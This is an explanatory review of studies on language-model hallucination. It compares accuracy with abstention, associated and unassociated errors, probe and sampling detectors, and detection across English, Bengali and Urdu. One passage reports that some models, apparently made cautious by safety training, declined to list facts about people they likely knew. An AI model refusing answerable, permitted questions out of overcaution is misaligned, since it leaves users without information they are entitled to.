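Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model answers wrongly or declines when it lacks a fact. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both described 38.8% of subjects correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and abstained on the rest, while Gemma hallucinated on 58.7% and hardly ever abstained. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions, which prevents errors but makes a model much less useful.

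*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of specialized knowledge in several professional and academic fields, reports accuracy separately from what it calls the hallucination rate. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right. By this definition, Llama's rate in the previous example is 49% and Gemma's is 96%. The rate can mislead on its own, because a model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, answers nine wrongly and declines one has a rate of 90%. The benchmark's main index instead penalizes wrong answers but not abstentions.

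In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) tested 20 models in September and October 2026. They asked each model to list everything it knew about subjects drawn at random from Wikipedia, and to return an empty list if it didn't know the subject. They then compared the statements with the subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages. The table shows how many of each model's statements these documents supported, and how many of the facts in the documents the model mentioned.

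| Model | Statements supported | Documented facts mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 83% | 9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 73% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39% | 35% |

No model mentioned more than 35% of the documented facts. GPT-5 nano looks the most reliable, but its answers contain very few claims. Unsupported statements aren't necessarily false, because 20 web pages contain only 55% of the information in 50 pages, by Giordano and Razniewski's estimate. The subjects also aren't extremely obscure, because the researchers left out those with short articles or few facts in Wikidata.

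Raising the reasoning effort led Claude Opus 4.6 to make more claims, both correct and unsupported. At low effort, it returned nothing for 90 of 500 subjects, and the documents supported 71% of its statements. At high effort, it returned nothing for only 15 subjects, and the share of supported statements fell to 54%. The share of documented facts that it mentioned rose from 17% to 31%. Reasoning effort made little difference to GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

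Giordano and Razniewski also tested models on 100 subjects that don't exist. GPT-5.4 made statements on 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 on 43 and Llama 4 Scout on 91. DeepSeek produced about 45 statements for each subject it wrote about, compared with about ten for GPT-5.4 and seven for Llama. A model could make reasonable statements about a few of the names, such as "iPhone 19 Pro", but far too few to explain these numbers.

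A model may return an empty list even when it has the knowledge. GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people, but for at most 16 of 100 subjects in any other category. The researchers suspect that safety training made it cautious about individuals. In a side experiment on successive GPT models, a combined score for support and coverage rose from 0.19 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.51 for GPT-5.5, but fell sharply at GPT-5 and again at GPT-5.2. Both of these models mentioned far fewer facts, while the share of supported statements stayed fairly high, so the drops may also reflect greater reluctance to answer more than any loss of knowledge.

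## Errors that look like correct recall

A model can reach a wrong answer in much the same way as a right one. Training text often mentions Barack Obama together with Chicago. If a model has learned a strong link between the two, the link helps it answer where he taught law but misleads it about where he was born, which was Honolulu. When asked for the birthplace of a person it has hardly encountered, the same model has no such link and produces a plausible city.

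In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) call the Chicago answer an associated hallucination and the plausible city an unassociated one. They argue that a model's hidden states mostly reflect whether it is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. If so, detectors should catch unassociated errors and miss associated ones. If associated errors mainly concern famous people, detectors should also work better on obscure subjects than on famous ones, which is the opposite of the common claim.

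### Sorting errors by what drives them

Cheang and colleagues gave two base models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, 12,293 unfinished sentences about people in Wikidata. Each sentence was missing the name of the person's father, mother or spouse, or the person's date of birth. Software compared the answers with Wikidata, and a language model judged the unclear cases.

To sort the wrong answers, the researchers blocked attention to the person's name, so the rest of the computation couldn't use it. They then used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the model's predictions changed. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.9 when it can use the name and 0.1 when it can't, with the remainder going to a single alternative, the divergence is 0.37. If the probability only falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the divergence is less than 0.01.

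A wrong answer counted as associated if its divergence was above the average for right answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

An error labeled "unassociated" may still depend on the person's name, though less than the average right answer does. An "associated" error depends heavily on the name, but the procedure doesn't show that the name and the wrong answer often appeared together in the training text.

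### What happens inside the model

Cheang and colleagues start from Geva and colleagues' account of how a model recalls a fact. The early layers build up information about the subject in the hidden states of its name. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last token of the prompt. The upper layers then pick out the attribute the prompt calls for.

Cheang and colleagues disrupted each of these steps at different layers. The disruptions that changed right answers most also changed associated errors most, while unassociated errors changed much less. This is partly because they had selected associated errors for their sensitivity to blocked attention. They acknowledge this, and treat the hidden-state disruptions as independent evidence. But corrupting a name's hidden states removes the same information as blocking attention, so the evidence is only partly independent.

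They also compared the hidden states without disrupting anything. The table gives approximate results for Llama.

| Measurement | Right answers | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the name's hidden states in the middle layers, relative to right answers | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Similarity of last-token states to one another at layer 25 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spread of probability over possible answers | Narrow | Narrow | Wide |

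The similarity figure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. In the early layers it is about 0.9 for all three groups. Information about the person then makes the vectors less similar, but less of it arrives for unassociated errors, so their vectors stay closer together and form a cluster that a probe can detect. Associated errors form no such cluster, and their vectors overlap almost completely with those of right answers.

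### How well detectors do on each kind

The researchers trained and tested detectors separately on the two kinds of error. They trained each probe on 1,000 right answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, then tested it on 200 of each. The table gives AUROCs for Llama.

| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
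| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Mistral's results were similar, at 0.63 and 0.92 for the last-token probe. At a threshold of 0.5, Llama's last-token probe caught 87% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged about 8% of right answers. For associated errors, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32% of right answers.

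Token probability did poorly partly because of how the errors were labelled. When a confident prediction depends on the name, its probability can drop further once the name is removed, so the sorting procedure tends to put confident errors in the associated group. Tan and colleagues' test of self-consistent errors had a similar built-in effect. The probe results are more informative, because the probes were trained on a thousand labelled associated errors and still did poorly.

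Training a model to decline had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to refuse questions that had drawn unassociated errors and to keep answering those it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had drawn unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had drawn associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among those it had answered correctly. When they trained it to refuse questions that had drawn associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions that had drawn such errors.

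### Famous and obscure people

Cheang and colleagues divided the people into three groups by monthly visits to their Wikipedia pages. The table shows Llama's results for the most-visited and least-visited groups, with the last column calculated from the others.

| Popularity | Right | Associated errors | Unassociated errors | Associated share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 1% | 94% | 1% |
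| Highest | 52% | 14% | 34% | 29% |

Almost all errors about the least-known people are of the kind that detectors catch well. The last-token probe has an AUROC of 0.93 on this kind and 0.69 on the other. If those figures held for both the least-known and the best-known people, its overall AUROC would be about 0.93 for the least-known and 0.86 for the best-known. This counts against the claim that detectors fail on rare subjects.

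A user would still receive far more false answers about obscure people. Suppose a detector flags 90% of unassociated errors, 40% of associated errors and 20% of right answers, which is close to what the last-token probes achieved at some thresholds. Out of 1,000 answers in each group:

| | Lowest popularity | Highest popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 950 | 480 |
| Errors flagged | 850 (89%) | 362 (75%) |
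| Errors passed | 100 | 118 |
| Right answers passed | 40 | 416 |
| Share of passed answers that are wrong | 71% | 22% |

The detector catches a larger share of the errors about obscure people, but the model gets so few answers about them right that most of the answers the detector passes are wrong. Of the 100 errors it misses about the least-known people, 94 are unassociated, so better detectors of the current type could still remove most of them, whereas 84 of the 118 it misses about the best-known people are associated. A detector that removed every unassociated error and nothing else would leave 17% of the remaining answers wrong for the least-known people and 21% for the best-known.

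These calculations assume that detection works equally well at every level of popularity, but it may work less well for obscure subjects. Popularity alone separates unassociated errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.87, so a probe could score well by detecting that a name is famous. That would not help within a group of people who are all obscure. The few right answers about obscure people may also rest on weak recall, and so look more like guesses.

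The 1% might also be higher in a chatbot. Cheang and colleagues used base models, and Huang and colleagues found on PopQA that later training makes models much more confident in wrong answers about little-known subjects.

### Detection accuracy within each popularity group

In *SPANUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) report detection results separately for each popularity group. Their detector, SpanUQ, is a probe with about 25 million parameters that reads three neighbouring layers of a model. It divides a long answer into short claims, such as "Polish physicist" or "1901" in a sentence about Marie Curie, and gives each an uncertainty score.

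SpanUQ learns from disagreement between samples. For each prompt, the researchers generated one main answer and 20 others. A language model judged whether each of the 20 supported a claim in the main answer, contradicted it or didn't mention it. The label for the claim is

u = contradictions / (contradictions + supports)

so a claim that 12 samples support and 4 contradict gets 0.25, and the 4 samples that don't mention it have no effect. SpanUQ learns to predict this number without the extra samples, much as a semantic entropy probe does for whole answers. With Qwen3-14B, its overall AUROC for identifying claims with a label of at least 0.5 was 0.939.

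The popularity results come from 200 biographies. AUROC was 0.953 for people whose Wikipedia pages get more than 100,000 visits a month, 0.951 for those with 10,000 to 100,000, and 0.937 for those with fewer than 10,000. The drop of 0.016 is small, but even the people in the least-visited group have some presence on Wikipedia.

Zhang and colleagues balanced the test set to represent different levels of uncertainty. As a result, the average label was nearly the same for the least-known people (0.31) and the best-known (0.29). In the unbalanced training data, the averages were 0.48 and 0.16. Balancing doesn't necessarily change the AUROC much, but it removes the difference in base rate that a user would face.

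The larger limitation is that the labels measure agreement, not truth. Five independent annotators checked 2,000 claims against outside references and found 18.6% of them false. Of the claims with high labels, 78% were false, but so were 8.6% of those with labels below 0.5. Because low labels were much more common, claims with low labels made up about 39% of all the false claims. Treating these false claims as safe raises SpanUQ's AUROC.

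SpanUQ is useful but less impressive when measured against the human judgments. Discarding the 20% of claims with the highest scores reduced the error rate from 18.6% to 10.5%, so it caught about 55% of the false claims. Zhang and colleagues didn't divide this result by popularity, so their experiment shows only that a probe can predict when a model will contradict itself about a little-known person almost as well as it can for a famous one. If Cheang and colleagues are right that errors about little-known people are mostly guesses, predicting contradictions is much of what is needed to detect those errors. It would help less with the errors that a model repeats about famous people.

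### Knowing the facts but failing to combine them

A model can also give a wrong answer when it knows every fact it needs. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, built a test called Scientist QA to find such cases. Each of its 2,925 questions describes a scientist in a way that fits two similar candidates, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. In a simplified example, the question gives a description that fits both Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, then says that the scientist did not formulate special relativity. A model that answers "Einstein" has relied on the well-known association between Einstein and special relativity and ignored the word "not".

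The researchers also asked two separate questions for each item, one about the fact that rules out the wrong candidate and one about whether that fact is compatible with the right candidate. The table shows how often models chose the wrong scientist when they answered both questions correctly and when they did not. "Low" and "high" refer to reasoning effort.

| Model | Overall error rate | Error rate, both facts known | Error rate, otherwise | Share of errors with both facts known |
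|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 41.3% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 19.0% | 39.7% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 6.3% | 37.2% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 2.6% | 28.9% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 2.0% | 19.0% | 78% |

Missing knowledge makes errors much more likely for every model except DeepSeek without reasoning, for which the difference is modest. But in most of these tests, more than half of the errors occurred even though the model answered both separate questions correctly. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses. More reasoning reduced Claude's error rate on known facts from 19.0% to 2.6%, while Gemini's rose slightly, from 2.0% to 2.6%. Gemini's low error rates should be treated with some caution because it also helped write the questions.

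When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting made no errors. The models can therefore make the comparison when given the facts, but they have difficulty retrieving the right fact at the right moment. In Zeng and colleagues' scheme, this failure would count as a reasoning-driven error, although a skewed link learned in training may have caused it.

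Fame doesn't explain the errors in any simple way. The wrong candidate was more famous in 61% of the questions, but every model made fewer mistakes on those questions. Claude's error rate at low effort was 17% on them and 34% on the rest. All the models also did better on questions with a very famous candidate. Hu and colleagues conclude that the misleading links are more specific, between a person and a particular award, institution or field. They couldn't check this directly because they had no access to the training data.

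Similar errors also occur in questions that aren't about people. In a second test, models chose between two everyday actions, and a tempting association pointed to the wrong one. For example, someone who wants to visit a car wash 50 metres away has to drive, but many models recommend walking because the distance is short. On 500 questions of this type, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek, even though the prompts contained all the information the models needed.

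Hu and colleagues tested detectors on Scientist QA, using answers from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows some of the AUROCs.

| Detector | All questions | Both facts known |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.657 | 0.671 |
| A more recent linear probe | 0.646 | 0.730 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.580 | 0.593 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.528 | 0.518 |
| Document checker comparing full profiles | 0.987 | 0.926 |

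None of the six general-purpose detectors that the researchers tried without documents scored above 0.66 on the full set, and the lowest scored 0.53. The document checker scored 0.987, but that isn't comparable because it received the scientists' complete profiles. The researchers had built the questions from those profiles, so they always contained the decisive fact. The result shows that these errors are easy to catch with the right documents, which may not exist for an obscure subject.

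### The wrong-key account

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, try to explain how a model can have the right knowledge and fail to use it. In their example, a prompt describes a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but wasn't associated with the All-Stars, and asks whether the musician is Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart. The model answers Clapton, possibly because it links him more strongly to the record label.

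They call each association that a prompt can trigger a key. The right key, k_r, leads to the right answer and the wrong key, k_w, to the wrong one. If each key reliably produces its own answer, the odds of a right answer to a question x depend on two ratios:

P(right) / P(wrong) ∝ [π(k_r) / π(k_w)] × [P(x | k_r) / P(x | k_w)]

Here π(k) is how common a key was in training, and P(x | k) is how strongly the question's wording is tied to it. Suppose the wrong key was three times as common in training as the right one, but the wording is tied twice as strongly to the right one. If the constant of proportionality is 1, the odds in favor of the right key are 2 to 3, and the model answers correctly 40% of the time despite having the knowledge.

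The formula depends on strong assumptions, including that the strength of a model's links between wording and keys matches how often they occurred together in training. Hu and colleagues prove a related theorem, in which the model follows the more common path, but they assume that the prompt doesn't change the balance between the two candidates. In Scientist QA, the prompt contains a fact that should decisively change that balance, so their assumption nearly presupposes the mistake.

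The experiments are more persuasive than the mathematics. Tong and colleagues neutralized single phrases, such as the name of an award, by replacing their input vectors with an average vector. This often changed the model's preference between the candidates considerably. When they asked the model to describe each candidate separately, it also tended to mention the phrase more often for one, even when the phrase applied to both.

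They then tested whether frequency in training causes such a preference. They invented 50 pairs of people and trained three models further on facts about them, varying how often some facts appeared. The more often a fact about a person appeared, the more it later shifted the model's answers towards that person. The effect was about ten times larger in Ministral-3 than in Llama 3.2.

Strong associations also occur in correct answers. Neutralizing a phrase shifted the model's preference by an average of 0.45 when the original answer was wrong and 0.50 when it was right. This is consistent with Cheang and colleagues' conclusion that heavy reliance on a learned association doesn't distinguish errors. Phrases with opposing effects distinguish them slightly better. They made up 19.3% of the pairs of phrases in questions the model got wrong and 13.7% in those it got right.

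Tong and colleagues built a detector that deletes the most influential phrase, tests the remaining phrases in the same way, and passes the pattern of changes to a trained classifier. If "Warner Bros. Records" caused a wrong answer, deleting that phrase should let the fact about the All-Stars determine the answer, which should change to Stewart. If the answer was right, deleting the decisive fact should leave the model undecided rather than switch it to the other candidate.

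This detector's AUROC on Scientist QA was 0.794, and 0.910 when the model knew both facts. It used no documents, so these errors do leave some trace inside the model, despite the low scores of the general-purpose detectors. A version trained only on scientists reached 0.931 on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. However, the method requires access to the model, many extra runs for each question and a rival answer. Scientist QA supplies the rival answer, but for arithmetic and reading comprehension another language model had to suggest one.

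### Matching detectors to types of error

Tong and colleagues use the same framework to divide errors into four types, each suited to different detectors. The last two columns show each type's share of Llama's errors on two benchmarks.

| Type of error | What goes wrong | Suitable detectors | Scientist QA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge deficit | The model has no clear answer even with the right key | Resampling, probes | 43% | 37% |
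| Wrong knowledge | The model has learned a false answer | Comparison with documents | 5% | 48% |
| Context distraction | The model knows the answer, but another key wins | Removing phrases | 35% | 11% |
| Unstable inference | No key clearly wins, so the answer varies | Resampling, probes | 15% | 2% |

The researchers assigned the types afterwards, by testing separately whether the model could answer and by sampling it repeatedly. The procedure differed between benchmarks, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

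Matching detectors to error types is sensible, but the results only partly support it. On Scientist QA, the phrase-removal detector does better when context distraction makes up more of the errors, as expected. On TriviaQA, it has an AUROC of 0.949, although only 11% of the errors are context distraction. Even if it ranked all of those perfectly, it would need an AUROC of about 0.94 on the rest to reach that score. On GSM8K, 47% of the errors are context distraction, but the detector scores only 0.747, while a linear probe scores 0.806. Tong and colleagues suggest that distraction in arithmetic is spread over many steps, which is plausible but makes the error type a poor guide to which detector to use.

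### Whether errors on known facts look different inside the model

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about hidden states. They separated errors due to ignorance from errors that a model makes despite knowing the answer. To test knowledge, they had three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answer each question six times after three worked examples. They counted a model as knowing the answer if it was right all six times and as not knowing it if it was never right, and they left out the questions in between.

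The researchers then changed the prompt and asked the known questions again. One version only told the model to be factual and precise. Others added a fictional persona, a story with typos about a struggling student, or three examples with false answers. The models got 4–24% of the known questions wrong, most often after the false examples. Even when told to be factual, they got 4–12% wrong. Gemma 2 9B had correctly named a solid with five flat faces as a pentahedron, but answered "pentagon" after that instruction. The prompts in this version also contained only one worked example instead of three, which may explain some of the errors.

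Telling the model to be factual regardless of any problems in the text corrected 9–51% of the errors on facts the model knew, but at most 3.2% of those due to ignorance. This supports Zeng and colleagues' point that the right remedy depends on the cause of the error.

Simhi and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on hidden states to distinguish right answers, errors due to ignorance and errors on known facts. On TriviaQA, the classifiers scored well above chance, though the researchers claim only to separate the two kinds of error "to some extent". If hidden states mainly reflect recall, as Cheang and colleagues argue, one might expect the hidden states for errors on known facts to resemble those for right answers.

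The two papers' conclusions conflict more than their findings do, because they categorize errors differently. A model that links Obama with Chicago but never learned that he was born in Honolulu may answer that he was born in Chicago. Cheang and colleagues would call this an associated error, but Simhi and colleagues would attribute it to ignorance. A model that knows a fact may also answer wrongly after reading three false answers, and its answer may have little to do with the subject. Simhi and colleagues would count that as an error on a known fact, but it could be unassociated in Cheang and colleagues' terms and therefore easy to detect.

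Cheang and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.69 for associated errors, but a probe could reach that score without detecting anything about truth. Every associated error lies above their threshold for dependence on the name, while right answers lie on both sides of it. If half of the right answers fell below the threshold, and the other half depended on the name about as much as the associated errors do, a detector that measured only this dependence would have an AUROC of about 0.75. The result therefore leaves open whether hidden states also carry some information about truth.

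Other results favour Simhi and colleagues. On Scientist QA, probes did slightly better when the model knew both facts. Orgad and colleagues' probe could often pick out a right answer that the model seldom gave, even on questions where the model usually repeated the same wrong one. A fairer test would take associated errors where the model can produce the right answer under other prompts, and compare them with right answers that depend equally strongly on the subject's name. If a probe still separated the two groups, it would have to be detecting more than recall.

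## Five languages: does detection fall as far as accuracy?

The claim that detectors fail where training data is scarce is easier to test across languages than across subjects, because a researcher can ask for the same fact in each language. Models do much worse in languages with little training text. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors decline as much.

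### The questions and the detectors

Datta and colleagues used English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, and they class Bengali and Urdu as low-resource languages. They built a dataset called mTREx from TREx, an English collection of facts from Wikipedia, and used GPT-4o-mini to translate the names. The questions are about the capital of a place, the country something is in, or a place's official language, with about 2,400 to 2,500 questions of each kind in each language. They also took about 5,000 questions on science and the humanities from Global MMLU, a translated version of the MMLU exam benchmark. Global MMLU has no Urdu questions.

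Two Mistral models, with 7 and 24 billion parameters, and two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion, answered the questions. They often switched to English, so the prompts told them to answer only in the language of the question.

Datta and colleagues tested two probes along with SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy. Both probes read the model's last layer as it produces the first token of its answer. One uses the output of the attention step, and the other uses the activations of the fully connected step after it. For the main results, they trained each probe separately for every model, language and set of questions, on 80% of the answers. They used a simple version of SelfCheckGPT that compares wording, and their version of semantic entropy grouped answers by the similarity of their text vectors instead of by entailment.

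### A large fall in accuracy and a small one in detection

The table gives averages over the four models. The AUROCs are for the activation probe.

| Questions | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Bengali | Accuracy, Urdu | AUROC, English | AUROC, Bengali | AUROC, Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 77% | 28% | 26% | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Country | 78% | 28% | 27% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
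| Official language | 81% | 31% | 38% | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| MMLU science | 61% | 42% | – | 0.80 | 0.66 | – |
| MMLU humanities | 66% | 42% | – | 0.79 | 0.62 | – |

On the Capitals questions, accuracy is 64% lower in Bengali than in English and 66% lower in Urdu, while the probe's AUROC is only 6% and 11% lower. The researchers repeated the probe experiment with 20 random divisions into training and test data. The average AUROC falls by 6% in Bengali and 8% in Urdu, so the result doesn't depend on one particular division. Detection sometimes improves as accuracy gets worse. In German, accuracy on the Country questions drops from 78% to 51%, but the AUROC rises from 0.84 to 0.90.

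Semantic entropy loses more than the activation probe on Capitals, with its AUROC falling from 0.71 in English to 0.61 in Bengali and 0.59 in Urdu. SelfCheckGPT falls from 0.74 to 0.66 and 0.67, so it loses more than the probe in Bengali but slightly less in Urdu. Some of semantic entropy's loss may come from the grouping step, if the text vectors distinguish Urdu place names less well. The probes also have an advantage over the sampling methods because they learned from about 2,000 labelled answers in the test language.

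This experiment varies the language of a question, not how well documented its subject is. For example, Llama 70B correctly named Mertzon as the capital of Irion County when asked in English or German, but gave other places in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, so it had learned the fact but couldn't produce it in those three languages. A model asked about a town hardly anyone has written about has nothing to retrieve in any language, and its errors may look different inside the model. Datta and colleagues could test this by ranking the places in their existing data by Wikipedia page visits.

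### A ratio for comparing the two falls

To compare the falls, the researchers define a Task Performance to Hallucination Ratio, or TPHR. For a language L, it is

TPHR(L) = log₁₀( |accuracy in English − accuracy in L| / |AUROC in English − AUROC in L| )

with accuracy and AUROC both on a scale of 0 to 100. For the Capitals questions in Bengali, accuracy changes by 77 − 28 = 49 points and the activation probe's AUROC by 79 − 74 = 5. The ratio is 9.8, and its logarithm is 0.99. A TPHR of 0 would mean that both changed by the same number of points, and a TPHR of 1 means that accuracy changed ten times as much.

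The TPHR is very sensitive when the AUROC barely changes. Datta and colleagues highlight a value of 1.71 for Mistral 24B on Capitals in Bengali. From English to Bengali, accuracy fell by 51 points and the AUROC rose by one, from 0.76 to 0.77. The TPHR would have been 1.41 if the AUROC had fallen by two points. Differences this small could easily be noise, since the researchers report a standard error of about 0.03 for the English AUROC and 0.02 for the Bengali one. The formula also ignores direction, so for the same drop in accuracy, a ten-point rise in AUROC would give the same value as a ten-point fall.

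A detector can even get a high TPHR when it is barely better than guessing in both languages. With Llama 70B on the humanities questions, SelfCheckGPT has an AUROC of 0.53 in English and 0.52 in Bengali. Llama's accuracy falls much more, from 80% to 63%, so the TPHR is 1.23, which rates SelfCheckGPT as extremely robust.

### Exam questions

The probes' performance falls much more on MMLU. In Bengali, the activation probe's AUROC is 18% lower than in English on science and 22% lower on the humanities, while accuracy is 31% and 36% lower.

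Even these percentages understate how much detection worsens, because guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, not zero. A detector whose AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.50 would do no better than guessing, but its AUROC would be only 38% lower. Accuracy has the same problem on questions with four options, where guessing gives 25%. A fairer comparison is how much of the performance above guessing is lost. The table makes that comparison for Bengali, assuming that guessing gives 0% accuracy on questions about capitals.

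| Questions | Fall in accuracy | Fall in AUROC | Accuracy above guessing that is lost | AUROC above guessing that is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 64% | 6% | 64% | 17% |
| MMLU science | 31% | 18% | 53% | 47% |
| MMLU humanities | 36% | 22% | 59% | 59% |

After this adjustment, the main result still holds for the Capitals questions but not for the exam questions, where detection falls about as far as accuracy. It also looks weaker for semantic entropy, which loses 57% of its AUROC above guessing on Capitals in Urdu.

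Lucky guesses may explain much of the difference between the two kinds of question. When a model picks one of four options at random, nothing inside it can show whether the pick is right. Mistral 7B is an extreme case. In Bengali it scores 23% on science and 26% on the humanities, about what guessing would give, and the probe's AUROC is 0.52 and 0.51. By contrast, a model that guesses at the capital of a county is almost never right, so a right answer nearly always means the model knew it.

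A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model either knows an answer or picks an option at random. Lucky guesses would then make up 11 of the 66 percentage points of accuracy on the humanities in English and 19 of the 42 in Bengali, or 17% and 46% of right answers. Even if the probe were equally good in both languages at telling knowledge from guessing, its AUROC would fall from 0.79 in English to 0.69 in Bengali. The measured value in Bengali is 0.62, so lucky guesses would account for more than half of the drop.

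### Whether a yes-or-no decision is easier

Datta and colleagues suggest that detectors hold up because their task is easier. A model answering a question has to choose each token from a huge vocabulary, and names in Bengali or Urdu usually break into more tokens, which the model has seen less often. A detector only has to classify the answer as right or wrong, whatever the language.

As evidence, they compare how spread out the two sets of probabilities are. For Mistral 24B on Capitals, the entropy of the first token's probabilities rises from 0.33 in English to 1.76 in Urdu. On the Country questions, the entropy of the activation probe's verdicts hardly changes, from 0.30 to 0.34. But these figures come from different sets of questions, and on Capitals the entropy of the probe's verdicts more than doubles, from 0.21 to 0.46. Because the probe has only two possible verdicts, their entropy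 cannot exceed 0.69 nats, which leaves it far less room to rise than the model's entropy.

Entropy is also the wrong measure here, because it reflects a detector's confidence rather than its accuracy. Two of the paper's other results count against the explanation more directly. The probes make the same yes-or-no decision on MMLU, yet their performance falls about as much as the models' does. A probe trained on English also makes a yes-or-no decision in Urdu, but it does little better than guessing.

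Another possibility is that many of the extra errors in Bengali and Urdu are guesses about names that the model doesn't recognize in those scripts. Cheang and colleagues found that probes catch such guesses far more easily than errors driven by a strong association. If this were the whole explanation, semantic entropy should also do well in those languages, since guesses tend to vary from sample to sample, but it does worse. Spelling differences could be responsible, because they can make a correct answer appear to vary.

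The questions may also have made the probes' task easier. Each set contains only one kind of question, and a few answers cover many of the cases. A probe that reads the last layer can probably identify which country or language the model is about to name. It could then do fairly well by learning which answers are usually wrong, without detecting any uncertainty about the particular place. Testing a probe on a kind of question it hadn't trained on would help rule this out.

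### Errors in translation and marking

The researchers checked 50 translated questions for each language and kind of question. Between 80% and 96% of the translations in each set were correct, and the lowest figure was for Hindi questions about official languages. Most of the mistakes were spelling variations in names.

Spelling causes more trouble in the marking. Software marked an answer right if it contained the exact reference answer, so a Bengali answer of "Kingstown" was marked wrong if the reference spelled the name with one different letter. Datta and colleagues compared the software's decisions with a person's on answers by Llama 70B. On the Capitals questions, the two agreed on 90% of answers in English but only 80–82% in the other languages. The software's errors outside English were mostly right answers it rejected, while in English it tended to accept wrong ones. For example,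 it accepted an answer that gave Hancock as the seat of Houghton County, because the county's name contains the correct answer, Houghton.

These mistakes exaggerate the fall in accuracy. The software scores Llama 70B at 86% on Capitals in English and 37% in Bengali. If every marking mistake went in the usual direction, the true figures would be about 76% and 55%, a relative fall of 28% instead of 57%. This estimate is crude because only 50 answers were checked per language. Wrong labels would also tend to push the measured AUROC towards 0.5, so detection in Bengali may be somewhat better than it appears. Correcting the labels would probably reduce both the fall in accuracy and the fall in detection, and narrow the gap between them.

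AUROC suits these data because wrong answers are much more common in some languages than in others. Mistral 7B gets only 5% of the Country questions right in Bengali, so a detector that called every answer wrong would be correct 95% of the time. The activation probe classifies 96% of the Bengali answers correctly, compared with 81% in English, but this doesn't show that it works better in Bengali. Its Bengali AUROC of 0.83 is more informative, though it depends on roughly 25 right answers in a test set of 500, and its standard error over 20 random divisions was 0.05. Even with that AUROC, most of the answers a detector let through at any ordinary threshold would be wrong, because 95% of all the answers are wrong.

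### Moving a probe from one language to another

Labelled errors are much easier to collect in English than in Urdu, so it would be useful to train a probe on English and use it in other languages. Datta and colleagues found that this works badly. The table gives the attention probe's average AUROC on the Capitals questions.

| Training data | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
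| Language of the test | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| English only | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| All five languages | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

A probe trained on English does about 35% worse in Urdu than in English, which puts it close to guessing. Training on all five languages recovers most of the loss, but requires labelled answers in Urdu.

The researchers explain the failure with a simple example in which one number separates right answers from wrong ones. In English, right answers have high values and wrong ones low, while in Urdu this is reversed. Each language is easy to sort by itself, but a threshold learned in English would misclassify almost every Urdu answer. The example doesn't match the results very well, because a complete reversal would give an AUROC near 0 and the measured values are near 0.5. This suggests that the pattern that separates right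 from wrong answers in English has little to do with the one in Urdu.

Training a probe on English instead of the target language lowers its score much less on MMLU. In Bengali, a probe trained on English scores 0.62 on science, compared with 0.64 for one trained on Bengali. The drop is small partly because even the Bengali probe scores low, but the form of the answers may matter too. Answers to these questions start with A, B, C or D in every language, whereas Bengali answers about capitals start in a different script from English ones, which probably affects what a probe on the last layer learns.

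Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, trained linear probes to recognize questions with a false premise, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?", in eight languages including Khmer and Lao. At the best layer of a model with 7 billion parameters, a probe trained on English was 89% accurate on English questions and 79% on Khmer ones. Transfer was best in the middle or upper-middle layers and worse in the last ones. Datta and colleagues used the last layer, which may explain part of their much larger loss.

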